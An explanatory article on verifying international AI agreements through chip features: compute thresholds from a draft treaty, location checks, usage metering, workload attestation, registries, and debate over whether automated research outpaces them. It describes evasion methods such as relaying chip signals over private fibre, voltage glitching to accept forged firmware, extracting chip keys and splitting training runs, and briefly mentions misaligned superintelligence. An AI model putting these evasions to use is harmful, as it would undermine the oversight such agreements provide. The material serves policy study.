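# Could automated research outpace hardware-enabled verification of AI agreements?

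## How AI chips can be used to check an agreement

Hardware-enabled verification means checking compliance with a rule about artificial intelligence (AI) through features of the chips that do the computing, or through equipment attached to them. Its main use would be in agreements between states. Two governments that agreed to limit AI development would each want evidence that the other was complying, but neither would gladly open its laboratories and source code to provide it. Many proposals therefore involve checking where the chips are, how much computing they do and what they run. These checks depend on how people build AI today, and research keeps changing that. As AI systems take over more of the research, the changes could come faster than negotiators and engineers can revise the checks. People who study these agreements disagree about whether this would happen.

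A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding decimal numbers. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the total number of FLOP is the usual measure of how much computing a training run used.

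An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for this arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the usual standard for comparison, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on sixteen-bit numbers. A leading model needs thousands of chips, so developers connect them in a cluster, with links fast enough for the chips to keep exchanging the adjustments each has calculated. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a frontier company uses.

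Negotiators look to chips largely because the other ingredients of AI, training data and algorithms, are information that anyone who has them can copy and send abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Outsiders can notice large training runs because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity. A government can stop a shipment of chips, and an inspector can count operations, so a rule can specify a number of them. It also helps that a few firms dominate production: Nvidia in the design of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC in their fabrication, and the Dutch company ASML in a crucial part of the factory equipment. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them would not affect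 the chips in phones, cars and washing machines.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows what such an agreement might contain. It is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants to halt the race towards AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and hold vetoes over its decisions. No government has adopted the text, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that the political will is missing. But the draft includes specific numbers, which make it possible to see where a check would take effect.

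The most important of them are compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which a rule applies.

| Training computation | Rule in the draft treaty | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only | A week to two years |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, when training an existing model further | Banned | More than ten weeks |
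| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

The ban would have covered models already on the market when it was drafted, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the compute threshold low to leave a margin for better training methods.

The draft also requires any group of AI chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can visit, because a limit on training runs achieves little if nobody knows who owns the chips for a long one. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer chip may count as several. Chips belong to the same group if they share a building, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a task over a network.

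The 16-chip limit partly reflects how long a cluster of that size would take to reach the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s that calculate in a faster eight-bit format, at half their peak speed, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. An undeclared cluster of this size could therefore pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. The limit also reflects price, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few hobbyists can spend. Detection was another consideration. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100.

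*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, distinguishes thresholds on total computation from thresholds on processing speed. The draft treaty applies the first kind to training runs and the second to clusters. The survey also says that an agreement has to specify which types of chip it tracks, and it excludes consumer graphics cards from its own analysis. Scher and colleagues try to avoid relying on chip types by counting combined capacity. Their rule covers any chips that could train or run AI and together exceed the limit, however they are marketed.

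Under the draft, inspectors would first check what the declared clusters do by working on site, with cameras and with measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Checks inside the chips would take over later, as the technology matures, because the drafters expect that owners could get round the security features of current chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that, of the layers of verification it compares, features on the chip offer the most transparency about what the chip is used for. However, the suspected party's own hardware would then help to produce the evidence, and the checks would depend on features built into the chip at the factory.

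### Location checks

A location check times a chip's replies to limit where the chip could be. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the method in detail. The verifier runs landmark servers, which are ordinary machines in known places. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, in effect a random number that the chip could not have seen before. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that the right chip replied, and records how long the exchange took.

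Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's message takes T milliseconds to reach the landmark, the chip is at most D = 200 × T kilometres away. The landmark measures the round trip, so it halves the time to get T. A round trip of 1 millisecond puts the chip within about 100 kilometres, and one of 10 milliseconds puts it within about 1,000. With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

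A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves almost nothing, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. According to IAPS, an average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. The sensible rule is therefore to set a time limit and investigate any chip that exceeds it, because that chip could be somewhere forbidden. The method can locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the landmarks and the algorithm. Satellite positioning is far more precise, but researchers have faked GPS signals with equipment costing about $200.

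Timing is harder to fake, though not impossible. To let honest chips pass, a verifier has to set the time limit above their slowest normal reply. A cheat can exploit the resulting slack by connecting a distant chip to the landmark over private fibre, which avoids the detours and queues of the public internet. *5G CATS* (2026), a design for location checks over mobile networks, estimates that each millisecond of slack allows about 100 kilometres of hidden fibre. On a default 5G connection, honest round trips ranged from about 27 to 57 milliseconds, a spread that would allow about 3,000 kilometres. On a 5G service meant for very short delays, the variation fell to 2.6 milliseconds in simulation, and the check then rejected every attempt to relay the signal over 300 kilometres.

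A location check need not reveal much. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a variant in which the protected device sends the challenge itself, measures the delay and then signs a statement saying only that it is in a permitted area. The device stays anonymous to the landmark. The check is not always possible. For example, a chip in a shipping crate cannot reply, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes. The method would satisfy the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress.

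A location check assumes almost nothing about how AI is trained, because a chip's location does not depend on the computation it performs. O'Gara and colleagues therefore expect new ways of spreading training over many sites to affect location checks less than other mechanisms. The check's assumptions are about hardware, since every covered chip must have power, a connection and a secret key that its owner cannot read out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the protection of that key the main security issue, because anyone who extracts it can let another device reply in the chip's place. The check also has narrow value. In the draft treaty, it could confirm that a declared cluster has stayed where its owner declared it, but it could not show whether the cluster is running a chatbot or a forbidden training run.

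### Usage metering

Usage metering keeps a protected count of how much computation a chip has done, like an electricity meter in a house. O'Gara and colleagues list several things designers could count: uses of the arithmetic units, traffic to memory, traffic to other chips, energy, and clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a processor). If designers count only one, clock cycles are a good choice because they are easy to track, fairly hard to falsify and roughly proportional to the arithmetic done. The chip signs each reading with its secret key, so a regulator can confirm that the reading came from that chip. The regulator can then add up the readings from a whole cluster and compare the total with a threshold.

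A counter can also control the chip. In a licensing scheme, the chip works only while it holds a valid licence, a small signed file that permits a set amount of computation. When the chip has used up the allowance, it stops or slows down until its owner obtains another. The obvious tricks have known answers:

- An owner might forge a licence. The chip therefore accepts only files that carry the issuer's signature, and it keeps the means of checking that signature in memory that nobody can rewrite.
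- An owner might use one licence twice. Each licence carries a number, and the chip refuses any that is out of sequence.
- An owner might copy a licence to other chips. Each licence names the single device for which it is good.

Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. In one proposal that Ansari describes, an AI chip whose licence has run out drops to 1% of its normal performance. Licences can also enforce a location check. *5G CATS* proposes giving each chip a short lease to compute, and a chip that misses a timed round of the check pauses until it passes the next one. A harsher design, which erases the chip's key after a single failure, would soon disable compliant chips, because any time limit will reject a few of their replies.

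Each place to put the meter has trade-offs. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power, but its designers meant them for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. Ansari judges using these counters to be the cheapest option and the weakest against a determined cheat. Another design spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each able to switch off an essential circuit. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. The redundancy is a strength, but the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single barrier around them.

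*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design, called FlexHEG, with two main parts. The first is the guarantee processor, a small and openly documented processor that monitors the AI chip and checks whether its work complies with agreed rules. The second is a secure enclosure around both the guarantee processor and the AI chip. The enclosure may be tamper-evident, so that opening it leaves traces an inspector can find, or it may respond to an intrusion by permanently disabling the chip. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", a component through which all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass. An owner then cannot bypass the guarantee processor without also cutting off the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card, which connects the chip to the rest of the cluster, a promising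 place for an interlock because engineers could replace it on existing machines.

The rules are software, and the parties can change them. For example, a device might accept an update only if three of five named governments have signed it. This flexibility matters a good deal for how long the design could last, because the signatories could agree to lower a FlexHEG threshold overnight, whereas changing a threshold built into the silicon requires replacing the chip.

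Counting for one chip is easy. A training run, however, may involve thousands, and a developer could disguise one large run as many small ones. Petrie and Aarne's answer is to make the count travel with the data:

1. Each chip starts with its memory cleared, and its interlock begins a new session with the counter at zero.
2. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches a log of every session that has contributed to that data, with the FLOP of each.
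3. The receiving interlock merges the log into its own. For a session that it already lists, it keeps the higher figure and does not add the two.
4. When a finished model leaves the cluster, it carries a signed log of all the computation that could have gone into it.

The third step prevents double counting. If one chip performs 2,000 operations, passes the result to a second chip that performs 1,000 more, and gets the data back, a simple running total would add the returned 3,000 to the first chip's 2,000 and give 5,000. The merged log gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such clusters already exchange.

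A developer could still evade the limit by stopping a run just below it, exporting the half-trained model, and bringing it back later disguised as fresh data with no history. Petrie and Aarne propose that outside data should either come with an auditor's confirmation of its origin or be delayed before use. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a delay of three months, a developer trying to reach 10^27 FLOP this way would need ten restarts and at least 30 months.

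Metering assumes more about AI than a location check does. It assumes that the amount of computation in a training run gives some indication of how dangerous the resulting model is, and that the meter counts the kind of arithmetic the training uses. Developers now use eight-bit instead of sixteen-bit numbers in some training, and a meter on the wrong arithmetic unit would miss that work. The draft treaty guards against this by counting operations either as performed or as their sixteen-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. On the hardware side, metering assumes that the run takes place on metered chips and, in the FlexHEG version, that an interlock monitors everything those chips exchange.

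### Workload attestation

Workload attestation provides cryptographically signed evidence of what code or model a chip ran. It is meant to distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted weather forecast that uses the same amount of computation, which a compute meter cannot do.

Checking an agreement with AI chips starts with a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is a walled-off part of a processor whose contents are protected even from the machine's owner. Nvidia's H100 has one. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it verifies that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. The system then computes a hash of the software that the user loads and signs it with a key that traces back to the fused one. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if a single letter of the software changes. A verifier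 who knows the hash of an approved program can compare it with the signed hash to check that the user loaded that program. Petrie and Aarne describe commercial work that extends the idea to a whole training history. The hardware keys sign the software that the machine loaded first, and a further key signs every piece of code or data that it loads afterwards. An auditor who receives the full logs can confirm that the training happened as the developer claims.

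This approach has two gaps. First, full logs expose a developer's secrets, so two rival states would want an automated check that reports only "compliant" or "not compliant". Second, a signed record proves that a developer ran a certain program, but not that the developer ran nothing else.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, addressed the second gap by having the chip record evidence itself instead of relying on its owner to offer it. (Chinchilla was a language model from Google DeepMind.) The chip's firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later. The developer keeps a record of the code, data and settings for each training run. Inspectors pick a sample of chips, collect the snapshots and ask the developer to account for them. If the record is accurate, repeating the recorded steps from one snapshot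 should lead to the next. If a snapshot matches no declared run, the developer has to explain it. To protect secrets, the steps could be repeated on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Petrie and Aarne add that the device can take snapshots at random moments and store only their hashes, while the developer keeps the full copies. The developer cannot swap in a false copy later, because its hash would not match.

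Snapshots from a sample of chips cannot cover every hour, so the verifier has to infer what happened in the rest. In the method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the data centre keeps a register of everything its chips did, inspectors confirm as much of it as they can, and they then assess whether the unexplained remainder is large enough for a violation. On the draft treaty's figures, 16 H100s need two years for 10^24 FLOP, which is about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 70% of them, 216,000 would remain, too few for a banned run. After a second month, though, the unexplained hours would add up to 432,000, enough for a banned run spread over both months. Inspectors therefore need to explain a very high share of the hours every month, or else show that the leftover hours could not have belonged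 to one run.

Engineers could also leave the chips alone and monitor the data entering and leaving a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing this at the link between a data centre and the outside world, where all of a cluster's traffic passes through a single point. This avoids having to trust thousands of devices that the other side owns.

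Attestation depends more than any other check on how AI is built today. Shavit's snapshots suit current training, which adjusts one set of weights in a long series of repeatable steps, on chips that hold those weights in memory. Compute accounting relies on a dangerous run being large enough to stand out from the work around it. A verifier must also be able to say which programs count as forbidden training, which is itself hard. In decentralised training, many independent parties lend their chips to one run without central control. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to weaken workload attestation and limits on cluster size the most, because it would be hard to tell how large the effective cluster was.

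### Registries and factory monitoring

All of these checks depend on a chip registry, a record of who holds each AI chip and where, from manufacture to disposal. Verifiers can't send a challenge to a chip, read its meter or collect a snapshot from it if they don't know it exists.

The draft treaty would give states 120 days to find their clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers. States would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, so a state could not explain missing chips by claiming they had been scrapped. Stocks below 16 H100-equivalents could stay outside the declared facilities, and states would promise only "reasonable efforts" to detect anyone buying up loose chips and assembling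 them.

A registry strengthens the other checks. IAPS points out that a smuggler can shift a chip's apparent position by perhaps a few hundred kilometres without arousing suspicion. With a registry, the smuggler would need large numbers of chips that are on record near their true destination. Metering and attestation depend on a registry more fundamentally, because a signature is useful only if the verifier knows which key belongs to which chip. The factory is the natural place to record this. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each state that monitors the manufacturing should publish its own list of keys, so that outsiders can compare the lists and spot discrepancies.

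Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the production of memory and logic chips, as well as testing, packaging and assembly, and halting production wherever monitoring is not possible. They think this is feasible because a few companies and plants dominate key steps in the supply chain. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, probably only two or three plants support the process that most AI chips use, ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. They also acknowledge that China is developing a domestic supply chain. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because advances in distributed training, in which one organisation trains a model across several distant sites, will let many modest data centres do the work of one large one.

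Monitoring has to cover existing chips as well as new ones. Even if monitored chips soon outnumbered the old ones a hundred to one, a few thousand untracked H100s could still do as much computation as before. Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number of unmonitored chips is what matters, and that number falls only if someone finds them.

### How a check goes out of date

A check can work as designed and still become useless if the quantity it measures stops tracking the danger. The ban at 10^24 FLOP reflects what models trained at that scale could do with the methods of 2025. If a better method produced the same abilities with a hundredth of the operations, a run that used to need 10^24 FLOP would need 10^22. The owner of 16 H100s could then finish it in a week without telling anyone, and every meter would still read correctly. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body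 lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the leading states have to approve. But lowering the threshold also lowers the limit on cluster size, and inspectors struggle to find small clusters.

The dangerous work can also move to chips that nobody checks. If training no longer needed fast links between sites, a developer might spread a run over many sites, each with fewer than 16 H100-equivalents. Consumer graphics cards might become good enough for the work. Someone might design an AI chip that needs neither rare memory nor ASML machines, and make it in a plant that is on no inspector's list. In all these cases, the thresholds would still mean what they meant before, but the registry would not cover all the chips that matter.

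An attacker can also defeat the device itself. Anyone who reads out a chip's secret key can falsify both its location and its meter readings. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on start-up security, in which the attacker disturbs the voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature on its firmware, so that the chip accepts a forged version. They assume that states can probably break the best enclosures available today, but the time and money needed per device are unknown. The amount matters because if every chip takes a laboratory a week of work, a cheat who needs thousands of chips will leave evidence. Ansari therefore argues for tamper-evident hardware, on the model of nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can break. A flaw that software can exploit on every chip of a given design would be much worse.

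The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would restrict research that undermines verification, including work on training methods that sharply cut the computation required, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and advances in AI chip design and fabrication. They also want the agreement in force before AI can do much of that research itself. They warn that an AI able to automate a substantial part of AI development could speed up the search for more efficient algorithms and so make up for limits on hardware. States would then have to control what finished models do as well as how developers train new ones, and the draft has no complete plan for that.

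## Three views of how long checks built into chips would last

Scher and colleagues want restrictions on research because they do not expect limits on chips to hold without them. Views on how long chip-based checks would last fall roughly into three groups. Sceptics expect research to outrun the checks whatever states do. Defenders think that the checks could work for a long time without limits on research, and that chips will remain easier to verify than anything else AI needs. Advocates of an early halt think that the checks can last only if states adopt them soon and restrict research as well. Several authors belong partly to two groups.

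### The case that research will outrun the checks

The timetable for the sceptical case comes from Ansari, who assessed twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker contributed the argument about computation and risk. Put together, the case runs like this:

1. A limit on training computation reduces danger only while the amount of computation gives a fair idea of what a model can do.
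2. Researchers keep changing that relationship, and nobody can say in advance by how much.
3. Researchers are also making it easier to train on scattered chips, so a large run need not take place in one conspicuous data centre.
4. Advanced chip-making is spreading to more countries, which leaves a few governments with less power to insist on security features in new chips.
5. The checks that a treaty needs most are the least developed, and would take six to eight years or more to build and install.
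6. By then, the conditions that make the checks workable may have gone.

In 2024, in a passage that Ansari quotes, Hooker called the relationship between computation and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expected fixed thresholds to fail. One difficulty is that a finished model can often do better by working longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training computation. Ansari also discusses distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs. The small model can come close to the large one's abilities while staying under the limit. A thorough inspection would still detect the large model's training, unless that happened before the agreement. But it would find nothing when a finished model works longer, because that involves no forbidden training run.

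Ansari cites an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the most important on-chip checks, and that enough chips would carry them four years after that. Ansari adds a deadline, estimating that governments could lose their leverage over chip-making around 2032 if distributed training and new chip industries advance quickly, or around 2036 if they advance slowly. Work that began in April 2026, when Ansari published these estimates, would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. The fastest programme would beat the 2032 deadline by a few months and the slowest would miss it by about two years, but even the slowest would beat the 2036 deadline by about two years. These are rough scenarios, and Ansari acknowledges drawing the feasibility ratings behind them from published literature without a formal survey of experts. Automated research would bring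 the deadline forward if it sped up distributed training or chip-making.

Even so, Ansari recommends that governments fund the missing checks now and start with simpler measures, such as chip registries and identity checks on large customers of cloud companies. Ansari largely agrees with advocates of an early halt about how urgent the problem is, but not about restricting research.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has an objection that would apply even if AI research stood still. Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, rejects the idea that AI is a separate thing to govern:

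1. What people call AI is an outgrowth of ordinary computing, which consists of devices, networks, data and software.
2. Its applications are so numerous and varied that no clear line separates them from the rest of computing.
3. Governing AI therefore means governing nearly all computing, including chip production, cloud services, the internet, data and software.
4. No state has supreme authority over that whole system, and states compete for power within it.
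5. Controls on this scale are either unworkable or demand an extraordinary concentration of power.

Applied to chips, this means that AI computing is "just distributed computing", in the phrase Ansari quotes, and that governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computers. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and thinks supporters of chip-based rules have to answer it directly.

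Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project, addressed the politics in June 2026, after the AI company Anthropic had said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. The group's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) predicts that states would have a strong incentive to break such an agreement and would not want rivals inspecting their advanced hardware and software. Even if inspectors could reliably detect a violation, the states that complied would have no way to force a large power to stop. The group had earlier tried to promote a neutral international body for attributing cyberattacks, and learned that the obstacle was getting rival states to commit rather than knowing what to do. It also disputes the claim that self-improving AI software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system, so its pessimism about an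 agreement has very little to do with automated research.

Defenders of the checks answer Mueller by narrowing what they want to govern. The proposals in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cover only projects that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the policy companion to their FlexHEG design, adds a practical example. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022 and revised its definition of them a year later. According to Aarne and Petrie, the revised definition covered the relevant chips well enough that buyers switched from legal workarounds to widespread smuggling. So a government can define AI chips well enough to regulate them, at least for a time and with revisions, although the US definition did not stop buyers from getting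 them illegally. If better methods ever let someone train a dangerous model on an ordinary gaming card, such a definition would no longer work, and governing AI really would mean governing computing in general.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* partly addresses the incentive to cheat with a simple model of when a state would do better to comply. The agreement is stable if inspectors catch cheating early enough to keep the cheat's chance of winning the race at 75% or less, if the participants put the risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10% or more, and if they consider victory no more than about one and a half times as good as the existing balance of power. These numbers fit together if the existing balance has a value of 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. A state that cheats then has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and, if it does, a 75%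 chance of winning, so it can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is almost exactly the value of the existing balance. Any greater danger or faster detection makes compliance the better choice. But the model assumes that governments already believe in the danger, and the Internet Governance Project doubts that they would commit in the first place.

### The case that chips will stay the steadiest thing to check

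Defenders of the checks don't deny that AI research moves fast. Their claim is a comparative one, and it has five parts:

1. Developers need data, algorithms and chips, and of these only the chips are physical objects that come from a few factories.
2. Better methods also help whoever has the most chips, so the most capable models will keep coming from the largest stocks.
3. An agreement can therefore follow the frontier of AI, without trying to hold every developer below a fixed level of ability for ever.
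4. The parties can change the rules inside the devices as AI changes.
5. They can also combine several kinds of check, so that one failure is not fatal.

The comparison with data and algorithms comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), as does Ansari's description of computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Chips could become harder to control each year and still be easier to control than a training method that can be sent in an email. Sastry and colleagues accept part of the sceptics' case. In a passage Ansari quotes, they expect training to need less, cheaper and more scattered computing power over time, and to become "consequently somewhat less governable".

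Distributed training looks like the most direct threat to this position. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that chips would still matter. In conventional training on many chips, several copies of the model work through different examples, and the chips constantly combine the adjustments each copy calculates. Newer "low-communication" methods let each copy work alone for much longer between exchanges. That greatly reduces the traffic, so slow links between distant sites may be good enough. But these methods do not reduce the arithmetic each copy must do to work through its share of the examples. Large companies can also quickly adopt any improvement that smaller rivals invent, and they can afford the very fast memory that often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

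Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful for the foreseeable future, but they are less confident about oversight. A developer could divide a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small job, as money launderers split a deposit to stay below a bank's reporting limit. In a fully decentralised network, there might be no central point from which to switch off a run. Their argument thus supports limits on the number of chips better than it supports checks on their use, since a country with few chips cannot train much however it arranges them. But treaties are more likely to involve countries with many chips, and their rivals would need to know what those chips were doing.

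#### Following the frontier

Aarne and Petrie answer Hooker without assuming that algorithmic progress is slow. They argue that a new method that lets a small developer do more with a hundred chips usually also lets a large developer do more with a hundred thousand. The large developer stays ahead and can use its better models to prepare defences before the older abilities spread. For example, a model that can find security flaws in software is less of a threat once a better one has helped repair them. They conclude that an international scheme probably needs to govern only the moving frontier, and that fixed limits on capabilities need not last indefinitely. They also think people will probably never be able to train a near-frontier model on a large number of home computers.

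This reply makes whether a check has lasted depend on the agreement's purpose. Suppose a method discovered in 2030 lets someone with 16 chips train a model that needed thousands in 2026. An agreement meant to supervise the frontier has not failed, provided that others have advanced further and built their defences, but one meant to keep anyone from reaching a certain level of ability, such as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, has. The two sides could therefore agree on the facts about algorithmic progress and still disagree about whether the checks had worked.

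The reply also assumes that defences are possible. Scher and colleagues believe they would be impossible against a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with human interests. They argue that the hardest problems of controlling AI are likely to appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. The most advanced developer's own system might then be the danger, so nobody can rely on that developer to protect everyone else.

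#### Rules that the parties can update

The parties could change FlexHEG's rules through software updates, but an update affects only the devices that install it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore proposes that each guarantee processor block its AI chip unless the processor regularly installs new firmware, for instance every three months. The parties could adjust that interval as needed. A new threshold would then reach every working device within months, and an owner could not preserve an old security flaw by refusing the update.

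The designers also suggest assigning AI systems to write new verification protocols, and spending at least as much computing power on other AI systems that look for faults in those protocols. If this worked, automated research would speed up repairs to the checks as well as attempts to get round them.

Automated research would not speed up everything equally. The designers expect very secure enclosures and sophisticated protocols to take several years to develop, and they warn that adapting the protocols to new AI technology could remain slow and expensive. Updates cannot help with chips that have no guarantee processor. A state that makes its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing ones without the device, so Aarne and Petrie expect governments to keep renegotiating which chips need it. When a change needs signatures from several states, the requirement protects each state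 from rules imposed by its rivals, but any one of them may be able to block the change, and getting the signatures could be the slowest step when the change is urgent.

Aarne and Petrie would register far more chips than they would supervise closely. Keeping a chip on a list costs little. If researchers later found a dangerous use for a type of chip that had seemed harmless, inspectors would already know where those chips were.

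#### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, makes the fullest case for redundancy. It divides the inspector's job into four parts: establishing that a developer's declared work happened as declared, that this work complied with the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large jobs, and that no large clusters remain undeclared. A cheat will exploit the part with the weakest check, so even an excellent check on declared training does little good if nobody is looking for secret data centres.

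A "layer" is a set of similar methods that could do all four parts without help from the other layers. Baker and colleagues identify six:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep protected records of what they do | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
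| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total chip use, while trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Technical problems remain, and inspectors need separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may be able to lie without detection |
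| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence from informants, computers and communications | Third parties find the evidence hard to confirm |

The value of the layers depends on how independent they are. If a violation had a one-in-two chance of escaping each of three independent layers, it would have a one-in-eight chance of escaping all three. For example, a stolen chip key might defeat the chip's own records without making a power meter less accurate or an engineer less likely to disclose the violation. Independent layers are a strong answer to the sceptics when the flaw is in one device.

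Using several layers helps less against changes that affect many of them at once. Baker and colleagues designed the layers for projects with thousands of chips. They think that network taps and features built into the chips might also work for small deployments of advanced models, but they doubt that checks relying on sensors or staff would, because a small job falls within a sensor's margin of error and needs few people. A training method that made small clusters dangerous would therefore weaken at least four of the six layers together. Automated research could further weaken the three that depend on people. If AI systems did most of the work in a secret project, fewer humans would know about it, and inspectors would have fewer people to interview.

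Baker and colleagues drew on 18 interviews with experts and outlined a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. They acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of the technologies. The layers that rely on people could start with much less preparation.

Baker and colleagues concede to the other groups that, as factories make more and better chips and researchers find more efficient algorithms, they do not expect any agreement to prevent a fixed amount of training, or a fixed capability, indefinitely. Like Aarne and Petrie, they would use verification to supervise the frontier while societies prepare their defences. If the preparations needed more time, states could slow the growth of computing power by limiting chip production and acquisition, and perhaps by restricting experiments on algorithms that require a lot of computation. Baker and colleagues call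 this a costly option, and it includes much of what advocates of an early halt want from the start.

### The case for an early start and limits on research

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the drafters of the treaty, has since studied how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, assumes an agreement much like the draft. Combined with the draft itself, the argument has six steps:

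1. A limit on training computation loses its force as methods improve, and lowering it helps only until the relevant clusters are too small to find.
2. An agreement that is to last for more than a few months must therefore slow the improvement itself, by restricting research.
3. States can do this while progress depends on a fairly small number of skilled people.
4. Once AI systems can do the research, restrictions on people achieve far less.
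5. Nobody knows how to prove that every copy of such a system is gone.
6. States therefore need to act before one exists, and since nobody can identify the last safe moment in advance, they need to act early.

Much of this depends on the difference between training and inference. Barnett notes that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but can run the result on a single cluster of a few chips. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies behind, because developers run many instances of the model on different chips and save it repeatedly. Even a government that tried to destroy every copy of a model could not prove to a rival that it had succeeded.

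For this reason, Barnett defines a "catastrophically dangerous" model broadly. The definition includes models that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build such a model, or be modified to do either. A system that automates AI research meets this definition even if it is harmless in every other respect, because it could produce better algorithms through inference alone. A limit on training would not prevent this, so inspectors would have to monitor inference, including on clusters previously too small for the rules to cover.

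Barnett lists fifteen developments that could undermine an agreement and judges how reversible each would be:

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI paradigms and greater abilities from longer inference; development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of autonomous models |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
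| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

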